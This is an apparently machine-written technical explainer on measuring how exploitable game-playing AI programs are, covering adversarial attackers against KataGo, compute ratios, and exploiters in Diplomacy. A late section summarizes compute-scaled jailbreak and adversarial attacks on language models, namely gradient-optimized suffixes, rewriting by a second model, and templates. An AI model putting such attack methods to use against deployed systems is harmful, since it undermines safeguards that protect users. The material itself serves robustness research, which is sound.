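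Starting the attacker from a copy of the victim's network has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues point out that starting from random weights encourages the attacker to look for weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger player. A copied network may also share the victim's misjudgements. If the victim's network wrongly rates a position as safe, an attacker with the same network has no reason to steer towards it. An investigator with white-box access can try both starting points.

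#### Weaker victims first

The staged Go attack weakened the victim by reducing its search. Earlier checkpoints can also serve as weaker victims if the developer has kept them, and the KataGo attack used both methods. If the victim has no search and no saved checkpoints, an investigator could replace some of its moves with random ones and gradually reduce the share of random moves.

The attacker may learn to exploit mistakes that the full-strength victim doesn't make. Going through the stages in small steps helps, because training then shows early that a trick has stopped working. Only games against the final victim count towards the measurement.

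#### The reward signal

In poker, each hand wins or loses a number of chips, so an attacker can tell a small loss from a large one and improve while it is still losing. In chess or Go, it learns only whether it won. If an untrained attacker would win one game in 10,000, it has a 90% chance of winning none of its first 1,000. In that case, it can't tell from the results alone which of its moves were better.

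One remedy is to give the network other things to predict. KataGo's design, which Wang and colleagues also used for their attackers, trains the network to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. The attacker can therefore learn something about Go even from games it loses.

An investigator can also change the training reward, for example by rewarding the attacker for losing by less. The bound remains valid as long as the final games are scored with the real payoffs. However, an attacker trained this way may learn to play cautiously and never try the risky line that wins.

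#### Training length

Timbers and colleagues trained their attackers for 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, compared with 800,000 steps in the standard AlphaZero set-up they copied. Each experiment still used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to play the games and four older TPU chips to train the network. The NashDreamer attackers trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the 30,000 their victims had trained for by the last checkpoint.

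A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the attacker has found a best response, though it is a natural point to stop training. In a game with only wins and losses, the curve is also flat before the first win. A second run from different random weights is often more informative than a longer first run, especially if the two attackers end up with different scores. If they do, the lower-scoring attacker stopped short of a best response, and the other may have too.

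The score can also fluctuate between updates of the network. Timbers and colleagues generally report the average over the last five updates, which cover about five million training positions, to avoid reporting a lucky peak. An investigator who wants the highest valid bound can instead pick the best saved version of the attacker and score it again in new games.

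## Counting the attacker's compute against the victim's

In chess and Go, exploitability alone can't distinguish a strong program with one losing line from a program that always resigns. Researchers therefore also indicate how hard the exploit was to find by reporting the compute used to train the attacker, often as a fraction of the victim's training compute, called the compute ratio.

### Why an attack needs a budget

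Without a budget, anyone with enough hardware could beat a Go program by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search more positions per move. Such a win reveals little, as a match reported in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) shows. Tseng, McLean and colleagues had retrained a KataGo network to resist attacks, which made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original network, which had taken 77% as much compute to train, won 66% of its games against the retrained one when both searched 4,096 positions per move. These wins give a valid lower bound on the retrained network's exploitability, but they don't point to any particular weakness, because the original won by being the better player.

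Tseng and colleagues define a victim's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. Dividing this amount by the victim's training compute gives a ratio that can't exceed 100% for a 50% win rate, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equal player. If the attacker can read the victim's weights, it can copy them and win half its games without any training.

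Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so any one attack gives only bounds. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, and the compute the attack used is an upper bound on the least compute needed to exploit the victim that much.

### Checking that the attacker isn't just a better player

An attacker can have a low ratio of its own training compute to the victim's because it learns more efficiently, even if it hasn't found a weakness in the victim. KataGo beat two older programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training (a V100 is a data-centre graphics card, and a GPU-day is one card running for a day). According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's design is several orders of magnitude more efficient than ELF OpenGo's. Judged by the ratio alone, KataGo would look like an attack on ELF OpenGo that needed very little compute.

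Wang and colleagues therefore also look for non-transitivity, where the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and human amateurs beat the attackers. A generally strong Go player wouldn't lose to amateurs, so the attackers must be exploiting something specific to KataGo and similar programs.

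An attacker that passes this test has almost certainly found a real weakness, but an attacker that fails may have found one too. For example, an attacker that starts as a copy of the victim and learns a single trick will use it to beat the victim, but will fail the test because it also beats nearly everyone the victim beats. In that case, an investigator could compare the attacker's win rate against the victim with the rate predicted from its results against other players, or study the games.

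### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training program to train their attacker. In ordinary self-play, the moves of both sides become training data. In victim-play, their version, the attacker plays a frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because it needs to beat the victim rather than imitate it. The attacker's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

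The attacker also needs a different kind of tree search, one that draws the victim's moves from the victim's own network, as in approximate best response. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search follows the moves that look best for the opponent. With that search, the attacker would expect the victim to avoid the blunder the attacker was trying to provoke.

This model of the victim takes little compute but assumes that the victim doesn't search. The exact model runs a fresh copy of the victim's search at every position where the victim is to move, which multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. Each of the attacker's moves would therefore take thousands of times as much compute against a victim with 4,096 visits. The exact model greatly helped the attacker that made KataGo pass too early, but it gave the final version of the ring-capturing attacker no advantage against victims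 with up to 128 visits.

Both attackers trained against progressively stronger victims. The passing attacker played six KataGo networks without search, moving on each time its win rate exceeded 50%. The ring attacker went through 28 stages, starting with a very early network and working up to the latest one, which it then faced with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072. From 2 visits upwards, it had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

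The passing attacker claims one corner and leaves a few stones in the large area the victim controls. When both players pass, the computer rules give the attacker its corner but give the victim no points for the area that still contains the attacker's stones.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a game against the ring attacker. It often doesn't drop until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

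The table shows the ring attacker's results with 600 visits per move. The patched victim is the one that Wang and colleagues prevented from passing early.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

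Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. More search helps it against the attack, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. They split the search into 1,024 parallel threads to finish those games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken a program at a given number of visits. A single-threaded search with the same number of visits might therefore have lost less often.

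### Turning GPU-days into a ratio

The passing attacker took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train and the ring attacker took 2,223.2. Wang and colleagues used four newer kinds of GPU and converted the totals to V100 GPU-days. Most of the work was playing games, so they based the conversion on how quickly each kind of GPU produced games. An A6000, for example, counts as 1.704 V100s.

KataGo's own training is harder to add up. Its developers documented the hardware for a private run, which used 28 V100s for 14 days, 36 for 24 days and 46 for 119 days:

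14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 GPU-days

After that, volunteers around the world contributed computing time, and nobody recorded the total. Wang and colleagues scaled up the private run by the amount of training data. The private run had produced 1,229,425,124 rows of data, and the network they attacked had trained on 2,898,845,681. Multiplying this out gives

6,730 × 2,898,845,681 / 1,229,425,124 ≈ 15,869 GPU-days

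The paper prints 15,881, a discrepancy too small to affect the ratios:

passing attacker: 20.4 / 15,881 ≈ 0.13%

ring attacker: 2,223.2 / 15,881 ≈ 14.0%

Wang and colleagues describe 15,881 as a lower bound, because the volunteers ran larger networks with longer searches than the private run had on average. If it is, the true ratios are lower. KataGo also stores and reuses network evaluations, which typically saves 20% to 50% of a search. Wang and colleagues note that if the later training reused them much more often, each row could have taken less compute than they assumed, and 15,881 might not be a lower bound.

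The ratio also depends on the unit. The ring attacker trained on 1.01 million games and KataGo on 56.6 million, so the ratio is under 2% by number of games, compared with 14% by compute. The attacker's games averaged about 190 seconds of V100 time each, compared with 24 seconds for a KataGo training game, because its later opponents searched thousands of positions per move. The number of games is the more relevant measure for an outsider who can play the victim only a limited number of times, while compute is more relevant for someone running their own copy.

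The ratio also depends on when training the attacker stopped. After 749.6 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's total, the ring attacker won 64.6% of games against the patched victim playing with 4,096 visits. After 1,206.2 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points. The extra training may have mattered more against victims that searched longer, but 7.6% is the more useful figure for beating this one.

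### Why a later study put the same attack at 10%

Tseng and colleagues studied the same attacker and victim, and put the attacker's compute at 10% of the victim's. They kept the attacker's figure of 2,223 GPU-days but re-estimated the victim's training at 21,681 GPU-days, because they calculated the compute for the volunteers' data differently.

They made two changes. The early part of the private run had used small, cheap networks, so they took the cost per row from the last 118.5 days only, when the run spent 5,451 GPU-days on 760,807,175 rows. They then added 25% to each of the volunteers' rows, because the volunteers' programs searched more positions per move. With 1,669,420,557 rows from volunteers, the total is

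6,730 + 1,669,420,557 × 1.25 × 5,451 / 760,807,175 ≈ 21,681 GPU-days

The 25% figure is a rough assumption, because KataGo mixes quick searches with full ones. The volunteers' quick searches were 25% longer than before and their full searches were 50% longer, so the true increase in compute is probably between the two. The table shows how each assumption changes the result.

| Cost of each row from volunteers | Victim's total GPU-days | Ring attacker's ratio |
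|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole private run | 15,869 | 14.0% |
| Average for its last 118.5 days | 18,691 | 11.9% |
| The same, plus 25% for longer searches | 21,681 | 10.3% |
| The same, plus 50% | 24,671 | 9.0% |

The later estimate is more realistic because it compares the volunteers' work with the most similar part of the private run. But the range from 9% to 14% comes entirely from how the victim's compute is counted, so a difference of a few percentage points between two published ratios may mean nothing. The published figures may also contain arithmetic errors. For a KataGo network from May 2024, Tseng and colleagues report a total of 41,511 GPU-days, but their formula gives about 38,300, which would raise the ratio for the attack on that network from 9% to 10%.

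### Ratios for defended programs

Tseng and colleagues tested whether three kinds of defence made Go programs more expensive to attack:

- KataGo's developers included positions from known attacks in its regular training.
- The researchers put a KataGo network through nine rounds of training, alternately improving an attacker and retraining the victim to beat it.
- They trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the ring weakness came from that design.

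New attackers beat all of them. In the table, "total ratio" is the published figure, which includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. "New training only" is the additional GPU-days divided by the victim's total. The attackers searched 600 positions per move.

| Victim | Attack | Attacker's win rate (victim's visits) | Total ratio | New training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
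| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% (4,096) | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 13% | 4.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% | 5.1% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% | 3.3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% | 0.7% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% | 3.6% |
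| After nine rounds | Ring, from an early checkpoint | 81% (512) | 5% | 4.4% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the original attacker | 91% (512) | 9% | 0.7% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% | 73% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't capture a ring. The victim gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

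The total ratios can give the wrong impression of whether a defence is working, because they also depend on how much the victim has trained. The attack on the May 2024 network used 3,671 GPU-days of total training, 65% more than the 2,223 used against the undefended network, and it won less often. The ratio still fell from 10% to 9%, because KataGo had kept training and its total had grown even faster. Comparisons between versions of one program should report the attacker's GPU-days next to the ratio.

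### Whether earlier training counts

The May 2023 attack shows why the last two columns differ so much. The original ring attacker had stopped working against that network, and a further 1,154.9 GPU-days of training brought its win rate to 47%, for a total of 3,378. Someone starting from nothing and following the same route would need all 3,378 GPU-days, while someone who already had the original attacker would need only the additional 1,154.9. For a developer, the smaller figure also measures how much work the new defence created.

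By that standard, some of the defences were weak. After KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the two December 2023 attackers, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

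This new attacker also shows that the compute used by one attack can be a loose upper bound on the compute needed. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, although it had trained against a different network. The attacker built for the December 2023 network had won only 27% after 1,098 GPU-days of additional training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against a long sequence of victims had held the slower attacker back, and that it had happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was difficult to improve. An investigator who had run only that attack would have overestimated the compute needed to beat the network.

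The nine-round victim raises another problem, because building attackers was part of its defence. Retraining the victim took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues count the first eight rounds' attackers, and the original ring attacker they were developed from, as part of the victim's compute. The final attacker's compute includes them too, so 6,332 GPU-days appear on both sides of the 26% ratio. Removing them from the victim's total alone would raise the ratio to 33%. Keeping the victim's full total but counting only the last round's 1,005 GPU-days for the final attacker would lower it to 3.6%.

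The transformer's 467% mainly reflects how little the victim had trained, so it is weak evidence that the program is extremely robust. Training the victim took 563 GPU-days, while the ring attacker used as the starting point had already taken 2,223. Without any further training, the ratio would have been nearly 400%. The extra training that raised the win rate from a few per cent to 78% took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's total. Repeating the victim's own training, which would use 100% of its compute, would be enough to produce a program that beats it half the time.

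### Failed runs, misconfigured runs and different hardware

The 14.0% for the ring attacker is the compute used in a run that worked. Wang and colleagues also trained an attacker from an early KataGo network, and it learned to exploit the patch against early passing. In some positions, whichever player moves first in an area loses stones there, so both players should leave it alone. The patched victim couldn't pass, so it had to move there and lose its stones. The attacker consistently beat the patched victim this way but lost to the unpatched one, so it had found a weakness in the patch rather than in KataGo's play.

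Tseng and colleagues report that one of their attackers, which started from a copy of the victim's network, showed no improvement over 50 million training steps. They also judged that a poor choice of early opponents had wasted about 420 GPU-days in one of the nine rounds.

Leaving out failed runs is reasonable when estimating how much compute the attack would take for someone who already knows the recipe. But it underestimates the compute used to discover the recipe, which matters for judging whether someone else would have found the weakness. A report can give both figures, and should at least state how many separate runs the researchers tried, because the run that used the least compute out of ten will understate what a typical run uses.

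Some published compute figures are also lower than what the researchers actually used. Tseng and colleagues discovered that they had run the transformer's network with needlessly precise arithmetic, which slowed its training and most of the attack on it, so they estimated how much compute each would have taken with the right settings. The victim's training actually took 1,247 GPU-days, compared with an estimated 563, and the attacker's additional training took 711, compared with an estimated 409. With the actual figures, the total ratio falls from 467% to 235%, and the ratio for new training alone falls from 73% to 57%. The corrected figures are better for planning another attack, but they are estimates. The paper gives both sets.

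Converting between kinds of hardware adds more uncertainty. Tseng and colleagues count a day on an H100, a newer and much more powerful card, as only 0.369 A6000 days, because that is how much training data it produced with software they hadn't tuned for it. They used few H100s, so this hardly affected their results. In a project that relied on H100s, a conversion like this would make the attack appear to use several times less compute than a well-tuned run on the same cards. Counting arithmetic operations avoids the problem, but it ignores how efficiently a program uses its hardware.

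### Compute spent during play

A ratio of training compute doesn't include the compute the attacker uses during each game. With 600 visits per move, about half of the attacker's evaluations use the victim's large network and the rest use the attacker's own small one, which takes roughly as much compute as 300 visits by the victim. Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, the attacker uses about 7% as much compute per move as its opponent. Against a victim that doesn't search, it uses about 300 times as much. The passing attacker achieved its 99.9% win rate against a victim that didn't search, so it exceeded the limit in the definition of training-compute robustness, which allows the attacker no more compute per move than the victim.

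Tseng and colleagues checked whether three of their attackers won only by searching more, by reducing the attackers' visits while keeping the victims at 512. These were the three that had done poorly against victims with longer searches. Without any search, they still won 13% to 29% of their games, and with 64 visits they won 55% to 91%. So they were exploiting real mistakes, but a win rate like 91% also depends on the attacker's search. Giving the original ring attacker more than 600 visits did not further improve its results against a victim with 4,096 visits.

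The victim can also defend itself by spending more compute during play. Tseng and colleagues measure how quickly a victim's win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more positions, and compare this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. Victims needed a larger increase in search to start beating the strongest attackers than to beat the copy, so search protects less against these attacks than against an ordinary opponent of equal strength.

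### Plotting success against compute

A single compute ratio covers only the win rate the attacker had when training stopped, so a curve is needed to show how the win rate changed as compute rose. To draw one, an investigator saves the attacker at intervals and plays each saved version against the final victim under the same settings. The horizontal axis should show the attacker's total compute, including any earlier training, with a mark where the new training began. Each level of victim search needs its own curve.

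The nine-round victim shows why it is worth comparing the attacker's compute with the victim's. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against it, starting from an early checkpoint of the ring attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. After about 500 GPU-days, the new attacker won more than 60% of games against the victim with 256 visits. The original ring attacker had needed longer to reach this level against the undefended KataGo. At 256 visits, the defended program therefore looks easier to exploit than the undefended one.

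At 4,096 visits, the comparison is reversed. The new attacker levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4% of its games, while the original had won 94% against the undefended program after 1,206. An investigator who reported only one point could have concluded that the defence had backfired or that it had worked almost perfectly. Both curves together show that the defence helped mainly when the victim could search for longer. The defended program still had a serious weakness at 4,096 visits, where the final attacker of the nine-round series won 59% of its games.

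Curves are much less useful for predicting what more training would achieve. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against long searches. Tseng and colleagues concluded that they couldn't predict how much more compute their 4% attacker would need for a good result at high visits. A drop in win rate can also be temporary. The gift attacker's win rate fell sharply at around 700 GPU-days, when the researchers increased its opponent's search too early, and recovered after they reversed the change.

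Another training run may reach the same win rate with much less compute. When there are several runs, the highest win rate that any of them reached at each level of compute gives the best available bound on the compute an attack needs.

### The same idea in language models

Researchers have also started to measure attacks on language models by compute. These attacks change the model's input text, and success usually means the model gives a harmful answer or a wrong classification. The compute is counted in a similar way, but the success rates aren't bounds on exploitability in the sense used for poker and Go, because the victim isn't playing a zero-sum game.

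In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average number of arithmetic operations spent on each. They summarize each curve by the compute at which half of the requests have succeeded. They tried three attacks on the base version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. One optimizes a string of added text using the model's gradients, one has a second language model rewrite the request, and one applies ready-made templates. All three succeeded on every request within ten attempts, so their final success rates were the same, but they required different amounts of compute. The gradient attack needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50% success, the rewriting attack needed 11.2 trillion, and the templates needed 9.2 trillion.

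These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula for compute, which includes an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each answer. At the paper's input lengths, a single judgement would take around 32 trillion operations, more than some of the totals for an entire attack. The ranking of the three attacks by compute is plausible, since the gradient attack evaluates 128 candidate texts at every step, but the exact figures need checking.

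Ehghaghi and colleagues report the attacker's absolute compute, without dividing it by the compute used to train the victim. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) express the compute per attacked example as a fraction of the victim's pretraining compute. They attack text classifiers of many sizes, mostly by adding a few words to the end of each input. Attack success rose smoothly with this fraction, and larger models were often slightly harder to attack at the same fraction. One set of their graphs includes a manual correction for a bug in the code that counted operations.

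Dividing by training compute largely removes the effect of a model's size. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token of text, and training takes about 6N, because each step also includes a backward pass that costs twice as much as the forward one. If an attack runs the model on T tokens and the model trained on D tokens, then

compute ratio ≈ 2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

The number of parameters cancels, so the ratio compares how much text each side processed. Howe and colleagues studied the Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the Qwen2.5 models, which trained on 18 trillion. An attack that processes the same amount of text has a ratio 60 times smaller against Qwen2.5, even if the two models are equally easy to fool. The same effect lowered the ratio for the May 2024 version of KataGo.

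These fractions also aren't directly comparable with the ones for Go, because a Go attacker trains once and can then play any number of games, while these text attacks start again for every input. For an attack on a million inputs, the fraction would be a million times as large.

Howe and colleagues also compare the attacker's compute with the compute the defender uses to train against attacks. For a spam classifier, they plot the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the defender's compute, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size they tested, so if both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 41% more compute to maintain its success rate when the defender doubles its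 own. The larger models needed more attack compute to begin with, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might take more compute to attack than to defend, if that trend continues beyond the 12 billion parameters of the largest Pythia model.

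## Games with more than two players or partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability can't lose on average if the players alternate seats. With more players, or payoffs that don't add up to zero, researchers can still calculate how much each player would gain if only that player changed policy. But even if that gain is zero for every player, keeping the same policy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

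### A three-player example

Suppose three players each pick A or B. A player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. The payoffs always add up to zero.

Let all three players choose at random with equal probability. A player who switches to always choosing A finds both of the others on A a quarter of the time and gets 0. They are both on B a quarter of the time, which costs 2, and they split half the time, which wins 1:

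¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0

Switching to B gives the same result. No player can gain by switching alone, so NashConv is 0 and the three policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two of the players always choose A. The third still chooses at random, so it matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average loss of 1 per game. If only one opponent switches to always choosing A, all three players still average 0, so neither opponent could have caused this loss alone.

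"All A" and "all B" are also equilibria, because a player who departs from either one alone loses 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can use policies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. In this game, a player from "all B" who plays with two players from "all A" loses 2 every time. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives the worst-case guarantee and the freedom to mix equilibria as two reasons why so much research has concentrated on two-player zero-sum games.

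The two-player formula for exploitability also subtracts the value of the game, and this game has no single value. The best average a player can guarantee is −1, by choosing at random. But if the two opponents randomize independently and the player knows their probabilities, the player always has a reply that at least breaks even on average. To hold the player to −1, the opponents must coordinate, for example by secretly flipping one coin and both choosing A on heads and B on tails.

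### Six measures and the questions they answer

Let uᵢ(π) be player i's average payoff when the players follow the policies π, and let π₋ᵢ be the policies of everyone except i. In the rows for correlated play, a is the combination of actions that a shared plan assigns to the players, and E is the average over the plan. C is a group of opponents who act together.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
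| Per-player gain | max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ), minus uᵢ(π) | How much could player i gain by changing policy alone? |
| NashConv | Sum of the per-player gains | How much could the players gain in total if each changed alone? |
| Coarse correlated gap | max over b of E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)], minus E[uᵢ(a)] | Would player i do better to ignore the plan and always play one action? |
| Correlated gap | max over f of E[uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)], minus E[uᵢ(a)] | Would player i do better to hear its part of the plan and then play something else? |
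| Loss to a coalition | uᵢ(π), minus min over σ of uᵢ when C plays σ and the rest follow π | How much can a group of opponents cost player i? |
| Guaranteed minimum | min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) | What does player i earn against the worst possible opponents? |

In the fourth row, f is a rule that swaps each action the plan might assign for another. If the coarse gap is negative, the player prefers to follow the plan, and the gap counts as 0.

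The three-player game shows how much the measures can differ. Both sets of policies below have a NashConv of 0.

| All three players | NashConv | One player's loss to a coalition of two | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Always choose A | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Papers on games with many players usually report per-player gain or NashConv. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability.

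### Gaps to correlated equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the two correlated gaps. Suppose a referee picks a move at random and privately tells both players to play it, so every game is a tie. A player who ignores the referee and always plays the same move also averages 0, because the opponent plays each move equally often. The coarse gap is therefore 0, and the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win by playing paper. The player can win in the same way after hearing any other move, so the correlated gap is 1 per game.

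The coarse gap matters because regret-minimizing algorithms reduce it. A player's coarse gap for the record of play is its largest regret divided by the number of iterations. Gray and colleagues note that with regret matching, the rule counterfactual regret minimization uses to choose actions, the average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In general, only the joint record of play converges, and only to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

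Agents that coordinated during training can do worse when each later plays its average policy independently. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. During training, they both chose A in half the rounds and both chose B in the other half, for an average of 1.5 each. Neither could have gained by changing its own choices. If each agent then plays its average policy, choosing A or B at random independently of the other, their choices often don't match and they average only 0.75. Either could raise its average to 1 by always choosing A, so NashConv, the sum of the two possible gains, is 0.5. Low regret during training is therefore little evidence of how agents will do when they play separately.

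### Measuring the loss to a coalition

When several attackers share the goal of making the victim lose, the investigator can treat them as one player whose payoff is the victim's loss. The problem is then a two-player zero-sum game against a fixed victim, in which the attacker's network controls more than one seat.

The members of a coalition have to be trained together. Suppose all three players in the example always choose A, and two of them want to hurt the third. If only one attacker switches to B, it pays the victim 1, but if both switch, the victim pays 2. An investigator who trained the attackers one at a time would wrongly conclude that "all A" was safe.

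Hidden information makes this harder. Two poker players can agree on their policies before the game, but showing each other their cards would be cheating, so the winnings of a pair that did wouldn't bound what legal opponents could achieve. If the attackers can't share their cards, they can't act like one player who sees everything the coalition knows. The exact best-response calculation then fails, because it relies on a single responder who never forgets anything.

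The size of the coalition also matters. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, six opponents acting together could presumably eliminate almost any player, however good its policy. Every agent's guaranteed minimum would then be close to zero, which wouldn't help anyone choose between agents. A coalition of two or three would be more informative.

### Attackers that want to win and attackers that want to do harm

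In a two-player zero-sum game, maximizing the attacker's reward is the same as minimizing the victim's. In other games, these two objectives can differ, so an investigator has to choose one. Suppose the victim's policy is fixed and the attacker has three actions.

| Attacker's action | Attacker's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Compete | 2 | 1 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −4 |

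Suppose the player in the attacker's seat would normally compete. An attacker that maximizes its own payoff cooperates instead, which raises its payoff by 1 and the victim's by 2. The attacker's gain of 1 is added to NashConv, so a positive NashConv can come from a change that would make everyone better off. An attacker that minimizes the victim's payoff chooses sabotage, which lowers the victim's payoff by 5 and its own by 3. The victim's payoff under sabotage is its guaranteed minimum.

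Which attacker to train depends on whom the investigator is worried about. A business rival probably wants to profit, while a saboteur may accept a loss. For cases in between, the investigator can train an attacker to maximize

attacker's payoff − λ × victim's payoff

where λ sets how much the attacker will give up to do harm. In the table, the attacker cooperates if λ is below 0.5, competes if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and chooses sabotage above that. So a small change in the assumed motive can change the victim's payoff from 3 to −4.

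The choice also matters in zero-sum games with three or more players, because an attacker may take most of its winnings from a player other than the victim.

### Diplomacy: one exploiter against six copies

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes down their moves in secret and reveals them at the same time. One player's units can support another's, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. The studies below use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk to each other.

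The usual test puts one exploiter in a game with six copies of the victim. The seven scores add up to 100%, so identical players average 14.3%. If the exploiter plays every starting position equally often, its average score minus 14.3 percentage points is a lower bound on exploitability as Gray and colleagues define it.

Anthony and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning and tested them with an exploiter that looks one turn ahead, much as local best response does in poker. On each turn, the exploiter follows these steps:

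1. Draw several complete sets of moves for the six opponents from the victim's policy.
2. Draw several candidate moves for itself.
3. Try every candidate against every set of opposing moves, and estimate the resulting positions with a value network.
4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

The strongest version drew half its candidates from the victim's policy and half from a network trained to imitate human players. It also used the victim's value network. It scored up to 48% against the finished agents, at least 33.7 points above an equal share.

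Training greatly improved the agents' match results but hardly changed the score of the strongest exploiter. In matches, one copy of the human-imitation network scored 1.1% against six of the best trained agents, while one of those agents scored 20.8% against six copies of the network. Training did lower the score of a weaker exploiter, which had only a few samples of the victim's moves and used a value network from a separate training run. Anthony and colleagues included this second test because people can learn to beat Diplomacy programs in a few games. Training therefore made the agents harder to exploit quickly, but an exploiter with full access to the policy could still beat them by a wide margin.

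Gray and colleagues studied two related agents later the same year. Their "blueprint" is a network that imitates human play. SearchBot, the full agent, uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium of the current turn, assuming that all players will follow the blueprint afterwards. The team tested several exploiters against both agents and against DipNet, an earlier imitation program.

| Exploiter | Six copies of | Exploiter's score |
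|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Blueprint | At least 54% |
| One-turn best response to the blueprint | Blueprint, less random | 69.3% ± 1.7% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | A network imitating SearchBot | At least 42% |
| One-turn best response to the blueprint | SearchBot | 11.1% ± 1.1% |
| Two human experts | DipNet | 39.1% |
| Two human experts | Blueprint | 22.5% |
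| Two human experts | SearchBot | 5.7% |

The one-turn best response needed no training of its own, but beat the blueprint by more than the trained exploiter did. Part of the difference may come from the blueprint's settings. The trained exploiter faced a version that played its less favoured moves more often, which Gray and colleagues had found made it less exploitable. Even so, the result is a good reason to try a simple search before training an attacker.

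Training an exploiter against SearchBot would have been too slow, because SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, so the team trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked that network instead. They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation, since the imitation is a weaker player. This is plausible, but the 42% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability, because the imitation and SearchBot play different policies. The team could have got a lower bound by playing the finished exploiter against SearchBot, which would have taken far fewer games than training did.

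The human experts had finished first and second in the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They played 35 games against each program, and met SearchBot last, after practising on the others. Gray and colleagues write in their abstract that SearchBot "is unexploitable by expert humans", which is too strong a claim for a test with two people and only 35 games. SearchBot's results in 116 games against the public imply a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points per game. If the experts' scores varied as much, their averages would have standard errors of around 6 points. Their 39.1% against DipNet is then clearly above an equal share, but their 22.5% against the blueprint might be above it only by luck.

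Gray and colleagues also tested for the "all A" and "all B" problem, since seven copies of SearchBot each compute an equilibrium separately and might settle on incompatible ones. They averaged the policies from independent computations and found about the same exploitability as for a single computation. This suggests that the copies are compatible, at least within one turn. The exploitability calculation covers only the moves SearchBot considers and assumes blueprint play afterwards, so it doesn't measure exploitability in the full game.

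None of these tests included two exploiters working together, which is a serious omission in a game about alliances. A single exploiter does benefit, though, because the six copies never deliberately team up against it.

### Why Pluribus was judged by matches

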